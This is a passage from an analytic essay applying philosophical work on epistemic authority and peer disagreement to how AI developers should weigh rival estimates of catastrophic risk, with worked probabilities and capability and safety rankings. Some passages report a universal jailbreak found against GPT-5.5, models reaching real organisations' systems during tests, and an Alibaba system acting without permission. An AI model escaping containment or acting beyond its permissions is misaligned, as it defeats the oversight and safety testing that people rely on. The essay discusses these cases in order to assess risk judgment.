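In another paper, also called *Epistemic Authority*, Constantin and Grundmann explain preemption as a case of undercutting defeat. An undercutting defeater is a reason to stop relying on certain evidence, rather than a reason to think the conclusion is false. If some widgets look red to you and you learn that they are under a red lamp, you can no longer judge their colour by how they look, and looking at more of them won't help. Similarly, an authority's belief gives you reason to think that a better judge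 has already evaluated your evidence, so you should stop relying on your own evaluation of it.

### Evidence the authority never considered

Jäger's most important objection for AI companies is that authorities don't know everything. He retells a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot had carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining why. Bocheński obeyed. Jäger suspects that Bocheński had good reasons for his plan that the instructor didn't know. If A threw out its failed test because B had said 1%, it would be discarding the evidence that B needed.

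Grundmann's version of preemption avoids this objection. It applies only if you have no reason to think that you hold evidence the authority lacks, that the authority relied on considerations outside its field, or that the evidence permits more than one rational answer. A knows that B hasn't seen the failed test, so the test still counts. Grundmann and Elga would therefore agree on most of this case. Both would have A accept B's judgment about everything B has seen, then add the test. Grundmann's restriction leaves open how much weight the test should get. Elga holds that A should weigh it as B would, which seems right because A is deferring to B for B's skill in judging such things.

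Constantin and Grundmann also have a reply for cases where a layperson can check the answer directly. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight and you look up at a clear sky and see nothing, you may trust your eyes. They say the question is then no longer in the astronomer's special field, because your method is as good as hers. Jäger points out that this has an odd consequence. Your method would be just as good if you did see the comet, so the astronomer would lose her authority on the question even though her prediction was correct.

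Grundmann's condition about rational answers matters too, because there may well be more than one rational estimate of AI risk. Meacham, in *Deference and Uniqueness*, criticizes a principle proposed by Daniel Greco and Brian Hedden. The principle requires you to share someone's belief if you think that the belief is permissible and that you have no relevant evidence they lack. Meacham objects that several incompatible beliefs might be permissible. If you have to bet on a fair coin at even odds, you may choose heads or tails, but nobody could require you to choose both. Suppose A knows of two superiors with the same evidence, one of whom estimates the risk at 1% and the other at 4%, and A considers both estimates reasonable. A can't be obliged to adopt both estimates.

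### Absurd and untrustworthy authorities

Lackey's best-known objection concerns absurd advice. Zagzebski discusses a doctor who tells a patient to take thousands of pills a day for life. Lackey asks how the patient could reject this advice if the doctor's word has replaced all the patient's own reasons. Zagzebski answers that the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Grundmann defends preemption but rejects this answer, because if the patient's own medical reasons no longer have any weight, the patient can't use them against the doctor.

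Grundmann thinks that a layperson needs reasons from outside the authority's field to reject the authority's advice. Other experts may disagree, the advice may contradict itself, or it may conflict with what another discipline has established. A could reject B's 1% because several equally competent companies say 20%, but not simply because 1% seems ridiculous. Grundmann accepts that this prevents laypeople from rejecting some absurd advice, but he doesn't think that is a serious problem, because things often look absurd to people who don't know much about them. A student in an introductory logic course might be certain that an argument is invalid when the instructor correctly says it is valid.

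Lackey also worries about people whose communities have taught them to trust the wrong authorities. Someone raised among white supremacists will probably choose authorities who share their views, and preemption would then stop them from using their own reasons to escape. Jäger replies that such leaders aren't authorities, since an authority must actually be better placed, but he admits this doesn't help people who can't tell the difference. Companies could have a milder version of the problem. If most of A's safety team had trained at B, they would probably rate B highly by standards they had learned there.

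Lackey's *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* adds the problem of experts who prey on the people relying on them. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* defends a narrower form of preemption, on which a layperson may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases. The problem can arise between competitors, since B might publish a low estimate to keep regulators away or a high one to slow A down. Under Grundmann's version, A could still cite B's commercial motives, because they lie outside the technical question. But A would have to set aside its technical reasons for doubting the estimate, even though those might be what first made it suspicious.

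Jäger's other main complaint is that preemption doesn't help people understand anything. Teachers usually want pupils to see which of their own reasons were good and where they went wrong, rather than drop those reasons and memorize the answer. A company that merely copies B's 1% doesn't know which features of the model that figure depended on, so it can't tell whether the figure still holds once it changes the safeguard.

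### Where the debate stands

Lackey argued in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* that there is no general policy on whether to add an authority's reasons to our own or replace ours with theirs. She thinks of experts as advisers whose opinions carry a lot of weight.

Recent writers have mostly looked for a view between hers and Zagzebski's. Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) is about when people should defer to AI systems, but his account works equally well for human authorities. He rejects preemption in favour of a total evidence view, related to Kelly's view about peers, on which people give an authority's opinion heavy weight alongside their other reasons. He thinks people should defer by default, except when the question lies outside the authority's proven field, the authority has shown bias or repeated errors, a comparable authority disagrees, or they themselves have reasons the authority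 plausibly didn't consider.

Lange and Grundmann nominally disagree, but they would often give A the same advice, which is to follow B on ordinary questions and still count its failed test as evidence. Lange's list shows when a developer should hold back from deferring, but not how far. Elga's guru formula shows how far when the developer has private evidence, so a developer needs both.

*The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* criticizes this compromise, arguing that some of the softened versions can't explain how a layperson could rationally go on disagreeing with an authority. Grundmann's later book, *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* (2026), develops a theory of rationality meant to respect the authority of experts while still letting laypeople scrutinize it.

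### Why complete deference is rarely right

Elga himself thinks people should hardly ever treat anyone as an expert or a guru. One reason is that his formulas apply to any opinion the adviser might have. He would believe his forecaster if she were confident of snow, but if she were confident that it would rain eggplants, he would decide she had gone mad. Likewise, A might accept anything from B between 0.1% and 30%, but if B announced a risk of one in a trillion, A should suspect a misprint.

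Grundmann thinks that, at least in ideal cases, the absurdity of the eggplant verdict isn't enough reason to reject it. But he concedes in a footnote that people sometimes have only weak evidence that someone is an expert. The expert's opinion then weakens their own reasons without cancelling them, and they may be able to reject an absurd verdict because it is absurd. AI companies surely have only weak evidence of one another's expertise, since they see little of each other's work and nobody has a long record of correct predictions about catastrophes.

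Elga's other reason is that even a perfect adviser doesn't deserve absolute trust, because you can't be certain that you are good at choosing advisers. A may have picked B for its famous researchers or its cautious public statements, neither of which shows that it estimates risk well. Even if A is right to trust B in general, it could be wrong to trust this estimate. According to *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025), a person's authority on a question depends on how well founded her belief about it is, but her expertise doesn't. So B could be the best judge of risk in the industry and still have little authority on this question if it spent only an afternoon on its 1% estimate.

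A can include this doubt in its estimate. Suppose A is 70% sure that it should treat B as a guru, which would put the risk at 9%, and that it would otherwise keep its own estimate of 2%. Its overall estimate is then about 7%, which is above the 5% limit, so it should still hold the model back. The estimate would fall below the limit only if A were less than about 43% sure of B.

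## When should a better-placed developer give way to less competent ones?

Suppose B, the better judge, is now the company with a model to release. B puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2%, and A puts it at 20%. Since A is B's epistemic inferior, the mistake is probably A's, but B can't ignore A's opinion just because it is probably wrong. Elga mentions "fakes and fools, who should be ignored", but a company can be a worse judge than B without being either.

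### Why an inferior's opinion counts

If B had never studied the question, it would treat A's answer as some evidence. It would be odd if that answer stopped being evidence once B formed its own opinion. Richard Feldman makes this point about peers, and it applies equally to an inferior who is right more often than not.

Suppose that on yes-or-no questions this hard, B is right 80% of the time and A 65%, with independent errors. When they disagree, A is right about 32% of the time. If B gives A's estimate a weight of 32%, B's own estimate rises from 2% to 7.7% with plain averaging, or to 4.3% with the geometric mean of the odds. So B could be fairly sure it was right about the evidence and still end up with an estimate above its 5% limit if it used plain averaging.

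B can discount A's opinion if B's advantages explain the disagreement. Perhaps A says 20% mainly because it thinks the model lacks a certain safeguard, and B added that safeguard last week. A would presumably change its mind if it knew. But suppose B has run forty tests and A has seen the results of thirty-five. If the other five results were unremarkable, they don't explain why A is so worried, and B should consider whether it has made a mistake.

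Even when B barely changes its estimate, it may have good reason to recheck its work. If a junior analyst at A claims that a table in B's assessment contains an error, B might think the analyst is probably wrong, but checking takes two minutes, and B should check as carefully as it would for a peer. B would need a much better reason to repeat a six-month study.

Some less competent developers deserve to be ignored. A company that is right half the time on yes-or-no questions is no more informative than a coin toss. If a company is right only 35% of the time, its answer is evidence for the opposite answer. If B starts out 80% confident, its confidence should fall to 68% when such a company agrees with it and rise to 88% when the company disagrees. B would need strong outside evidence to treat a rival this way, or it would be bootstrapping.

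A good record can also be misleading. If nine releases in ten are safe, a company that calls every release safe will be right 90% of the time, but B learns nothing from its opinion. B needs to know whether the company would have answered differently if the release had been dangerous.

### One good judge against many worse ones

In an example from Frances, 200 people each have a minute to add up a list of two-digit numbers. You get 540 and later learn that 192 of the 200 got the same answer. Your best friend, who is much better at arithmetic than everyone else in the study, got 530, and he sticks to it after hearing about the others. Frances thinks you may stay about as confident in 540 as you were. Your friend is unlikely to have made a mistake, but 192 people are far less likely to have all made the same one on an easy sum.

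Frances reaches a similar conclusion about an imaginary poll of 2,300 people whom you regard as your superiors on some question. Of these, 2,200 agree with you, 50 disagree and 50 are undecided. You then meet a dozen more superiors who know about the poll and still disagree with you. Frances thinks you may conclude that the dozen have made a mistake, unless you have reason to believe they are vastly better judges than the people in the poll. He says the same about a version where everyone is your peer.

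In these cases you are in the majority, and B is like the friend who got 530. Frances suspects that the friend overestimates either his own ability or the chance that so many people would make the same mistake. But he allows that one of the dozen could reasonably believe, and might even know, that she is a better judge than the 2,200. Whether the better judge should give way therefore depends on how much better she is and how many people disagree with her.

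Suppose companies C and D are also right 65% of the time, everyone's errors are independent, and the odds were even before anyone gave an opinion. B says the evidence doesn't support a risk above 5%, and the others say it does. B's opinion favours its own answer by 4 to 1 (0.8 ÷ 0.2). Each of the others' opinions favours the opposite answer by about 1.86 to 1 (0.65 ÷ 0.35). Because the errors are independent, we can multiply these odds.

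If only A and C disagree with B, their combined evidence is about 3.4 to 1, so they have a 46% chance of being right and B is still slightly favoured. If D joins them, the combined evidence is about 6.4 to 1 and their chance of being right rises to 62%. B should then think it is probably wrong, even though it is a better judge than any one of its critics.

The majority in Frances's sum is stronger evidence than a majority of three companies answering yes or no. It is larger, and people who get a sum wrong usually get different wrong answers, while everyone who gets a yes-or-no question wrong gives the same answer. Suppose a sum had eleven equally likely answers and mistakes were spread evenly over the ten wrong ones. With the same 80% and 65% success rates, two inferiors who agreed with each other against the superior would have an 88% chance of being right, compared with 46% on a yes-or-no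 question.

Frances doubts that any precise formula determines how much a given number of dissenters should change your view. Real companies' success rates are unknown, so the figures here only illustrate the trade-off between the number of dissenters and their competence.

### Frances's Disagreement Principle

Frances proposes a general rule for when you should give up a belief, or become much less confident in it, because peers or superiors disagree. You should do so if and only if the disagreement gives you evidence that meets three conditions:

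- The evidence is significant for you, meaning that it is at least comparable in force to the evidence you already have.
- It is new to you.
- It strongly suggests that you reasoned badly, that one of your starting points is faulty, or that you have missed or underrated strong evidence against your belief.

To explain the first condition, Frances imagines someone who sees 1,000 swans in a year, all of them white. That is strong evidence that all swans are white, but it makes almost no difference to someone who has already seen 400,000 white swans. Similarly, the friend's answer of 530 is strong evidence against 540, but not significant for someone who knows that 192 people got 540.

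The second condition matters when B already expects opposition. If B knows that a fifth of companies object to every release, it learns little from one objection. The first objection should worry B more if it expected everyone to agree.

A starting point can be an attitude rather than a belief. Frances imagines jurors who agree on all the evidence but differ in how much they fear believing something false. AI companies could differ in the same way if one wanted proof of danger before stopping and another wanted proof of safety before going ahead. Frances admits he doesn't know what someone should do after discovering such a disagreement.

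He also calls the principle "almost certainly false but useful", and it has problems. It covers only peers and superiors, so B would have to extend it to competent inferiors. It also doesn't address small changes in confidence, which matter a great deal to a company whose estimate is just under its limit.

The first condition causes the most trouble. B's evidence is worth 4 to 1 and each critic's is worth less than 2 to 1, so B could dismiss A, C and D one at a time, much as Kelly's mathematician could have dismissed her colleagues. B should therefore consider all its critics together. To respect Independence, it also has to measure the strength of its own evidence without relying on the disputed reasoning.

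### When opinions aren't independent

The three companies outweighed B only because their errors were independent. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and treats the number of experts on each side as one of five kinds of evidence. Like Kelly, he warns that having more experts on one side isn't always stronger evidence for it. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he believes, a layperson who has heard the guru learns nothing more from the followers' agreement.

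His argument uses Bayes' rule. Suppose X and Y both believe a claim H. Their agreement multiplies the odds of H by

[P(X believes H | H) ÷ P(X believes H | not-H)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, and H) ÷ P(Y believes H | X does, and not-H)]

The first bracket measures how much X's opinion alone supports H, and the second measures how much Y's adds. If Y always copies X, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing if Y follows X 80% or 40% of the time, provided that Y is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right. Y's agreement supports H only if Y is more likely to agree when H is true than when it is false.

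Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind this argument isn't true in general. He says Goldman's examples are unconvincing and his formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. Coady also gives a qualified defence of going by the number of experts on each side. The algebra is hard to dispute, but it is much less clear that people who get their opinions from others are usually as uncritical as the guru's followers.

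Jennifer Lackey points out that a person who relies on someone else may first have checked the answer or made sure the source was reliable. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, agrees that such a person's opinion can count, but defends the idea that completely dependent opinions add nothing. On his account, Y's opinion is completely dependent on X's if knowing what X believes would let you be certain what Y believes before hearing from Y. A student who checks a copied answer and might correct it isn't completely dependent on the student he copied from.

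Suppose C bases its verdict on A's report, but would catch half of A's mistakes and never rejects a correct verdict. C's agreement then doubles the odds that A is right. This gives A and C a 48% chance of being right against B, slightly higher than if C had done its own independent study. A good reviewer's agreement can therefore give B as much evidence as that of another independent critic.

Coady also discusses what economists call information cascades, in which people follow earlier opinions instead of their own information. Suppose A and C publish independent findings that B's model is too dangerous. D's tests, which are as reliable as theirs, suggest that it isn't. D reasonably decides that two findings outweigh one and announces that the model is too dangerous. B now hears three critics and puts the probability that they are right at 62%. But D would have said this whatever its tests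 had shown, so the correct probability is 46%.

D could avoid misleading B by also publishing what its own tests suggested. Dellsén recommends something similar for experts in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*. He distinguishes what an expert believes, all things considered, from what she accepts when she speaks as an expert. For example, a doctor giving a second opinion can set aside the first doctor's diagnosis even if it affects what she privately believes. Dellsén argues that, other things being equal, agreement among experts who judge for themselves is a better guide to the truth than agreement among experts who defer to each other. If D had reported its own result, B would have counted two findings against one and put the chance that its critics were right at 32%.

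### How independent are AI developers?

AI companies might make the same mistakes for several reasons. They hire from one another, and Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. They also read the same published research, use similar tests and sometimes rely on the same outside evaluators.

Opinions can be dependent even if nobody copies anyone else. Barnett imagines that Dawn tells the sex of a chicken by its head movements, while millions of other people go by its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should think the two answers equally likely. Similarly, if A, C and D run the same published test on B's model, they will repeat any mistake built into the test, even if they have never spoken to one another.

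Shared training has a weaker effect. Barnett describes a teacher who explains some topics well and others badly, so her students tend to get the same problems wrong. People who learned to assess models at the same company could similarly share blind spots. A shared motive can also lead to shared errors, since all of B's rivals might benefit if B delayed its release.

To detect dependence among its critics, B has to find out whether they tend to be wrong together. Frequent agreement isn't enough to show it, because two independent judges who are each right five times in six will agree at least two-thirds of the time just by both usually being right.

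Even a modest suspicion that B's critics share a source makes a large difference to the probability that they are right. The table gives this probability for cases where all of them disagree with B. The middle column assumes a 20% chance that they all took their answer from one source that is right 65% of the time, and an 80% chance that they judged independently.

| Critics, all in agreement | Independent | 20% chance of a common source | All copying one source |
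|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| 2 | 46% | 41% | 32% |
| 3 | 62% | 46% | 32% |
| 5 | 85% | 43% | 32% |
| 10 | 99% | 33% | 32% |

In the middle column, unanimous critics never outweigh B. Ten independent judges who are each right only 65% of the time would rarely all agree, so if they do, they probably had a common source. If nine of the ten disagreed with B and one took its side, B could rule out the common source, and there would be a 97% chance that the nine were right. Dissent also makes the majority in Frances's sum more convincing, because seven people besides the friend failed to get 540, which suggests the participants weren't all copying one answer.

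Critics with different strengths can be even more informative than independent ones. Barnett notes that if two people rarely make mistakes in the same area, they will rarely agree on a wrong answer. So B should worry more if its critics include a company with unfamiliar methods and staff from another field than if they all work much as B does, even if that company is a worse judge overall.

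## Does being ahead in building AI make a developer a better judge of its dangers?

It is hard to tell which AI company judges risk best, but fairly easy to tell which one builds the most capable models. If company A is ahead of company B, A might argue that B should defer to it about the danger because A understands the technology better. But a company is a superior only on a particular question, and the danger involves several questions, so A may be B's superior on some of them and not on others.

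### Breaking the disagreement into parts

A's 2% and B's 20% might each be the product of three smaller estimates.

| | A | B | B's figure ÷ A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is capable of causing a catastrophe | 50% | 80% | 1.6 |
| If so, its safeguards fail | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| If so, nobody outside the company prevents the catastrophe | 40% | 50% | 1.25 |
| **Catastrophe** | **2%** | **20%** | **10** |

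The companies disagree on every line, but mostly about safeguards. Suppose B accepts that A, which builds the better models, is also the better judge of what this model can do. If B adopts A's 50% and keeps its own figures for the rest, its estimate falls from 20% to 12.5%, and it still thinks A should stop. If A accepts that B is the better judge of safeguards, A's estimate rises from 2% to 10%. Each company has then deferred completely on one question, and both think the release is too dangerous.

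A's lead helps most with the first line. A has the model before anyone else and can test it with its refusals removed. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades nine AI companies, reports that the leading developers test such versions. But judging danger also requires studying people, as in human uplift trials, which measure how much a model increases its users' ability to cause harm. None of the nine companies ran such a trial on the flagship model that the Institute assessed.

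Judging safeguards requires skill at getting round them, and outsiders can find holes that the developer of a leading model has left. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which the UK government's AI Security Institute rated the most capable model in the world at individual hacking tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of bypassing the model's safeguards. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this, but the government testers weren't able to check the final version properly.

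The third line depends on attackers, customers, rivals and governments, so it requires knowledge of crime, politics and war. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, and the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days, citing national security. Knowing how to build the model presumably didn't help Anthropic predict the suspension. A developer also may not know what its customers are doing. The Future of Life Institute recounts that when interviewers pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children during the US campaign against Iran, he said he didn't know how the military had used the system.

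The table leaves out how dangerous later models will be, which matters when a company decides whether to keep training. Neither A nor B can observe those models yet, so both have to extrapolate. As the leader, A sees each new ability first. Anthropic, for instance, could watch its Mythos model find thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities before its rivals had anything similar to study. This gives A a slightly longer trend to extrapolate from, but it may be no better at extrapolating.

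The 5% limit in the table is also an assumption. How much risk is acceptable is partly a question of values, and building better models doesn't give A special authority to decide how much danger other people should live with.

### Experts outside their field

A would be overreaching if it claimed authority on all these questions because of its skill in one of them. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) names this mistake, in which someone competent in one field passes judgment in another where they aren't. For example, Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for campaigning against atomic weapons, later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat serious diseases. When medical researchers tested this and found otherwise, he accused them of fraud and careless science.

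Ballantyne argues that expertise requires enough evidence to answer a field's questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. He calls a question hybridized if answering it requires evidence or skills from more than one field. His example is what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. How risky it is to release an AI model is surely a hybridized question too. Ballantyne argues that if you answer such a question and realize that you lack another field's evidence or skills, you have a reason to be less confident in your answer, unless you have some defence against that reason.

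A could say that its own methods are good enough, just as a mechanic who has run a reliable five-minute test on an engine can reasonably skip one that takes hours. Ballantyne agrees about the mechanic but thinks the comparison fails. The mechanic has good reason to think the quick test is sufficient, but someone who knows a question is hybridized has good reason to doubt that one field's methods are enough to answer it.

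He considers three defences that a trespasser might offer. One is that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute. This is reasonable to say of astrology, but A could hardly think it about biosecurity, and it would have to learn a good deal of biosecurity to show that it was true. Another defence is that the trespasser's own evidence settles the matter. But if A had conclusive evidence for 2%, it should be able to explain why informed people still disagree.

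Skill at building AI may not carry over to judging its dangers. A leading developer would be most tempted to argue that it does, because people who can build such complicated systems are clever and cleverness seems useful everywhere. Ballantyne answers with psychological research on when skills transfer from one task to another. In a 1908 experiment, which other researchers repeated in 1941, boys shot at an underwater target. Those who had learned how water bends light adjusted better when the experimenters changed the depth. The old and new tasks were almost the same here, but transfer often fails when tasks differ more. Children in Brazil who could do sums while selling corn and peanuts in the street couldn't solve similar problems on paper at school.

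People can also apply a skill where it doesn't fit. Researchers told middle school students that a ship had 26 sheep and 10 goats on board, then asked how old the captain was. About three-quarters gave a number, and one boy explained that he only had to add. A developer could make a similar mistake by treating its safeguards' failure rate in automated tests as the chance that a determined attacker will get through.

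Another of Ballantyne's examples is closer to A's situation. The psychologist Samuel Wineburg asked historians and high school students to explain a battle of the American Revolution from fragmentary and conflicting documents. Even historians trained in another period or country did better than the students, but specialists in American history did best. A probably judges the danger of AI-designed pathogens better than most people do, but worse than a team that also understands pathogens. B needs to know whether A is a better judge than B, not whether A is better than most people.

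Ballantyne thinks people should usually doubt that their skills have transferred to a new field, because they lack the background knowledge those skills depend on and have no record of success there. If a classical pianist claims to play bebop without having studied it, we should ask to hear some. AI companies can't demonstrate skill at judging catastrophic risks in the same way, so both A and B have reason to be less confident.

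Ballantyne is writing about individuals, whereas a company can hire experts from every field it needs. He would welcome that. He suspects that most important questions can't be answered without trespassing on other fields, and suggests that people do it with colleagues from those fields who can check their conclusions. They can also make conditional claims. For example, A's engineers could say that the model adds little danger if attackers can't get past a certain safeguard, and leave security specialists to judge whether attackers can.

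But a developer can employ experts without listening to them. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. If A's biologists put a risk at 20% and its executives put it at 2%, the company's estimate doesn't reflect the biologists' expertise.

In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley are more generous to trespassers, arguing that people have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognized. They add that a justified trespasser must also have a good sense of how and to whom to defer, which involves taking the other field's opinions and debates very seriously. This seems a reasonable standard for A. Its engineers may well be able to read security research competently, but if they disagree with most of the people who produce it, they should suspect that they have missed something.

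### Experience, money and optimism

A's lead is still some reason to trust its judgment of the dangers. Companies near the frontier have partnerships with outside testers, documented testing procedures and programmes that pay people to report flaws. They also have to deal with failures that other companies only read about.

These advantages come from years of work near the frontier, so having the top model this month adds little. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model on one of several indexes of overall capability, published by the research organization Epoch AI, has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median leader has stayed on top for about seven weeks. If the company with the top model were always the best judge of risk, A and B could alternate as each other's superior several times a year without either learning anything about risk.

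A lead can also make a company's judgment worse. The leader may have more revenue to lose from a delay, and money can help sustain an opinion that began for other reasons. Ballantyne mentions that manufacturers of vitamin C tablets funded Pauling's campaign and made fortunes. But commercial interest is not a reason to trust B more than A, since B would benefit if A held back.

A subtler problem is selection, since underestimating the risk can put a company in the lead. Suppose the true chance that a planned model causes a catastrophe is 8%, and five equally competent companies estimate it at 2%, 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%. Each builds the model only if its estimate is below 5%. The first two go ahead and become the industry's leaders, with an average estimate of 3%. Both have underestimated the risk, though they may take comfort from agreeing with each other. This is the unilateralist's curse at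 an earlier stage, when companies decide what to build rather than what to release.

Today's leading AI companies may not be the most optimistic in the industry. The Future of Life Institute reports that the leadership of Mistral, which came last in its index, consistently downplays the risks of frontier AI, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have endorsed slowing down under certain conditions. Public statements are weak evidence, though, and the Institute itself finds them a poor guide to how companies behave. The comparison also leaves out the people most affected by this kind of selection, those who never started a company because they thought frontier AI was too dangerous to build.

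### Comparing capability and safety rankings

The most capable AI companies tend to do well on safety, as we would expect if the ability to build AI brought good judgment about its dangers. But it is hard to say why they do well.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models, into a single scale. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The table uses each company's highest-scoring model in Epoch AI's data up to mid-June 2026. This cutoff best matches the latest AI Safety Index, which appeared in July but uses evidence collected up to 3 June. The safety scores work like American grade averages, where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

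| Company | Best model | Capability score | Capability rank | Safety score | Safety rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 1 | 2.28 | 2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 2 | 2.66 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 3 | 2.01 | 3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 4 | 1.32 | 4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 5 | 0.87 | 6 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 6 | 0.88 | 5 |
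| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | 7 | 0.47 | 8 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 8 | 0.65 | 7 |

The table omits Mistral, which scored 0.33 on safety. Of the 28 pairs among the other eight companies, 25 are in the same order on both measures. The exceptions are OpenAI and Anthropic, Alibaba and Z.ai, and DeepSeek and xAI. In each of these pairs, the capability scores are less than one point apart and the confidence intervals overlap almost entirely. For example, OpenAI's interval runs from 158.4 to 170.3 and Anthropic's from 158.2 to 169.2. Two of the models came out after 3 June, but replacing them with their companies' previous best models doesn't change the order.

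The capability order has changed since June. By November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Epoch AI warns that capability scores can also make some models look more capable than they are, because developers can tune their models to do well on particular benchmarks. It adds that there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models (those anyone can download) do this more aggressively.

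The safety scores come from seven experts in AI research and governance, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The Future of Life Institute chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and gave them evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and whistleblowing. Each expert graded the areas they knew about and decided how much each indicator mattered. The Institute averaged the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential.

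Most of the evidence is public, so companies largely control what the experts see. The Institute admits that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice and that it can't verify individual companies' claims. It also sent every company a survey, and the five that replied (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) have the five highest scores. Companies earn credit for replying, and their answers also give the experts more to reward.

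On some indicators, a company's score depends on which side it takes in a dispute among the companies. One such indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. A developer could lose marks for rejecting the ban even if it had good reasons.

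More importantly, the experts graded what companies do and publish, not whether their risk estimates are accurate. A company could document its tests thoroughly and still estimate a risk at a tenth of what it should be. The most relevant part of the index is the grade for risk assessment, and the order of those grades matches the order of capability less well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all got a C+, and Meta got a D+. xAI had the lowest capability score in the table but got a D-, above Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek, which all failed.

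The leaders don't do well in absolute terms either. The highest grade was a D+ in what the Institute calls existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. Reviewers found that even the top three companies had no explicit safety strategy. One reviewer criticized their reliance on interpretability, research into what happens inside a model, arguing that detecting a problem doesn't prevent it. Even the developer most skilled at a technique can be wrong about whether it is enough.

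The two rankings could also match overall because large companies can afford both large models and large safety teams. The rankings would then look similar even if nobody learned anything about risk from building models. A developer that knew nothing else about two rivals could still reasonably expect the much more capable one to have better safety practices, but it couldn't use capability to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic.

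### What the 2026 test incidents reveal

The latest grades don't reflect disclosures made later in 2026 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, the top four companies in both rankings. Each disclosed that its models had reached real organisations' systems during tests. A test is supposed to be a safe way to find out what a model can do, and presumably none of the four meant to involve anyone else. If so, each misjudged what its own model could reach from its own test, which is much easier to judge than the chance of a catastrophe.

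Counting the incidents that companies have admitted to is not a reliable way to rank them, because the count depends on how many tests a company runs, how often its models escape, how often it notices and how often it tells anyone. Suppose company A runs 1,000 tests, its models escape in four of them, and it notices and publishes all four. Company B runs 500 tests and its models escape in ten, but it notices only five and publishes one. A has published four times as many incidents as B, although B's models escaped five times as often per test.

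The same uncertainty applies to a company that has disclosed no incidents. It may contain its models well, run few tests, miss incidents when it does test, or keep quiet about what it finds. A disclosure at least shows that someone found the incident and that the company was willing to admit it. The AI Safety Index gives some credit for this. Its experts accepted that one of Alibaba's systems had acted without permission, but praised the company for handling the incident properly.

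Even so, the four disclosures don't show that any of the companies is a superior in judging risk. Handling an incident well is a different skill from predicting it. Knowing what each company had expected beforehand would be more informative. A company that had put the chance of such an incident at 10% and prepared for it would have shown better judgment than one that had considered it impossible, even if both reported one incident.

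An incident can still change a developer's view of its own estimates. Suppose A's model escapes from a test that A thought was sealed. This suggests that A overrates its own precautions, the point on which A and B disagreed most, though it gives little reason to doubt A's judgment of how governments would react to a catastrophe. If A raised its estimate of the chance that the safeguards fail from 10% to above 25%, and changed nothing else, its estimate of the risk from the release would exceed 5%.

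## How can a developer tell which of its rivals judges risk better?

Suppose a smaller developer, C, plans to release a model much like A's. C knows that A puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2% and B puts it at 20%, and C has no settled estimate of its own. C has the same 5% limit, so it would release the model if it accepted A's estimate but not if it accepted B's. It can't just believe whichever company builds the better models, so it needs other evidence of how well each company judges risk.

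Goldman calls this the novice/two-experts problem. A novice hears two apparent experts contradict each other, and has no opinions on the subject that he trusts enough to decide between them. Experts can assess one another more easily by using what the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls calibration. A chemist, for example, can check a colleague's claims against what she already believes about chemistry.

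C is only partly a novice, because it employs people who train and test models. It can therefore calibrate A and B on much of what they publish. But it can't see the private evidence behind either estimate, and it can't calibrate them on the disputed question without assuming an answer. Goldman separates statements that a novice can't understand from statements that a novice understands but can't check. C would understand A's training records, but A won't show them.

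C is then like a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree about a crime. The juror didn't see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence for judging intellectual experts: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree with them, how people who assess experts rate them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

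### The arguments they give

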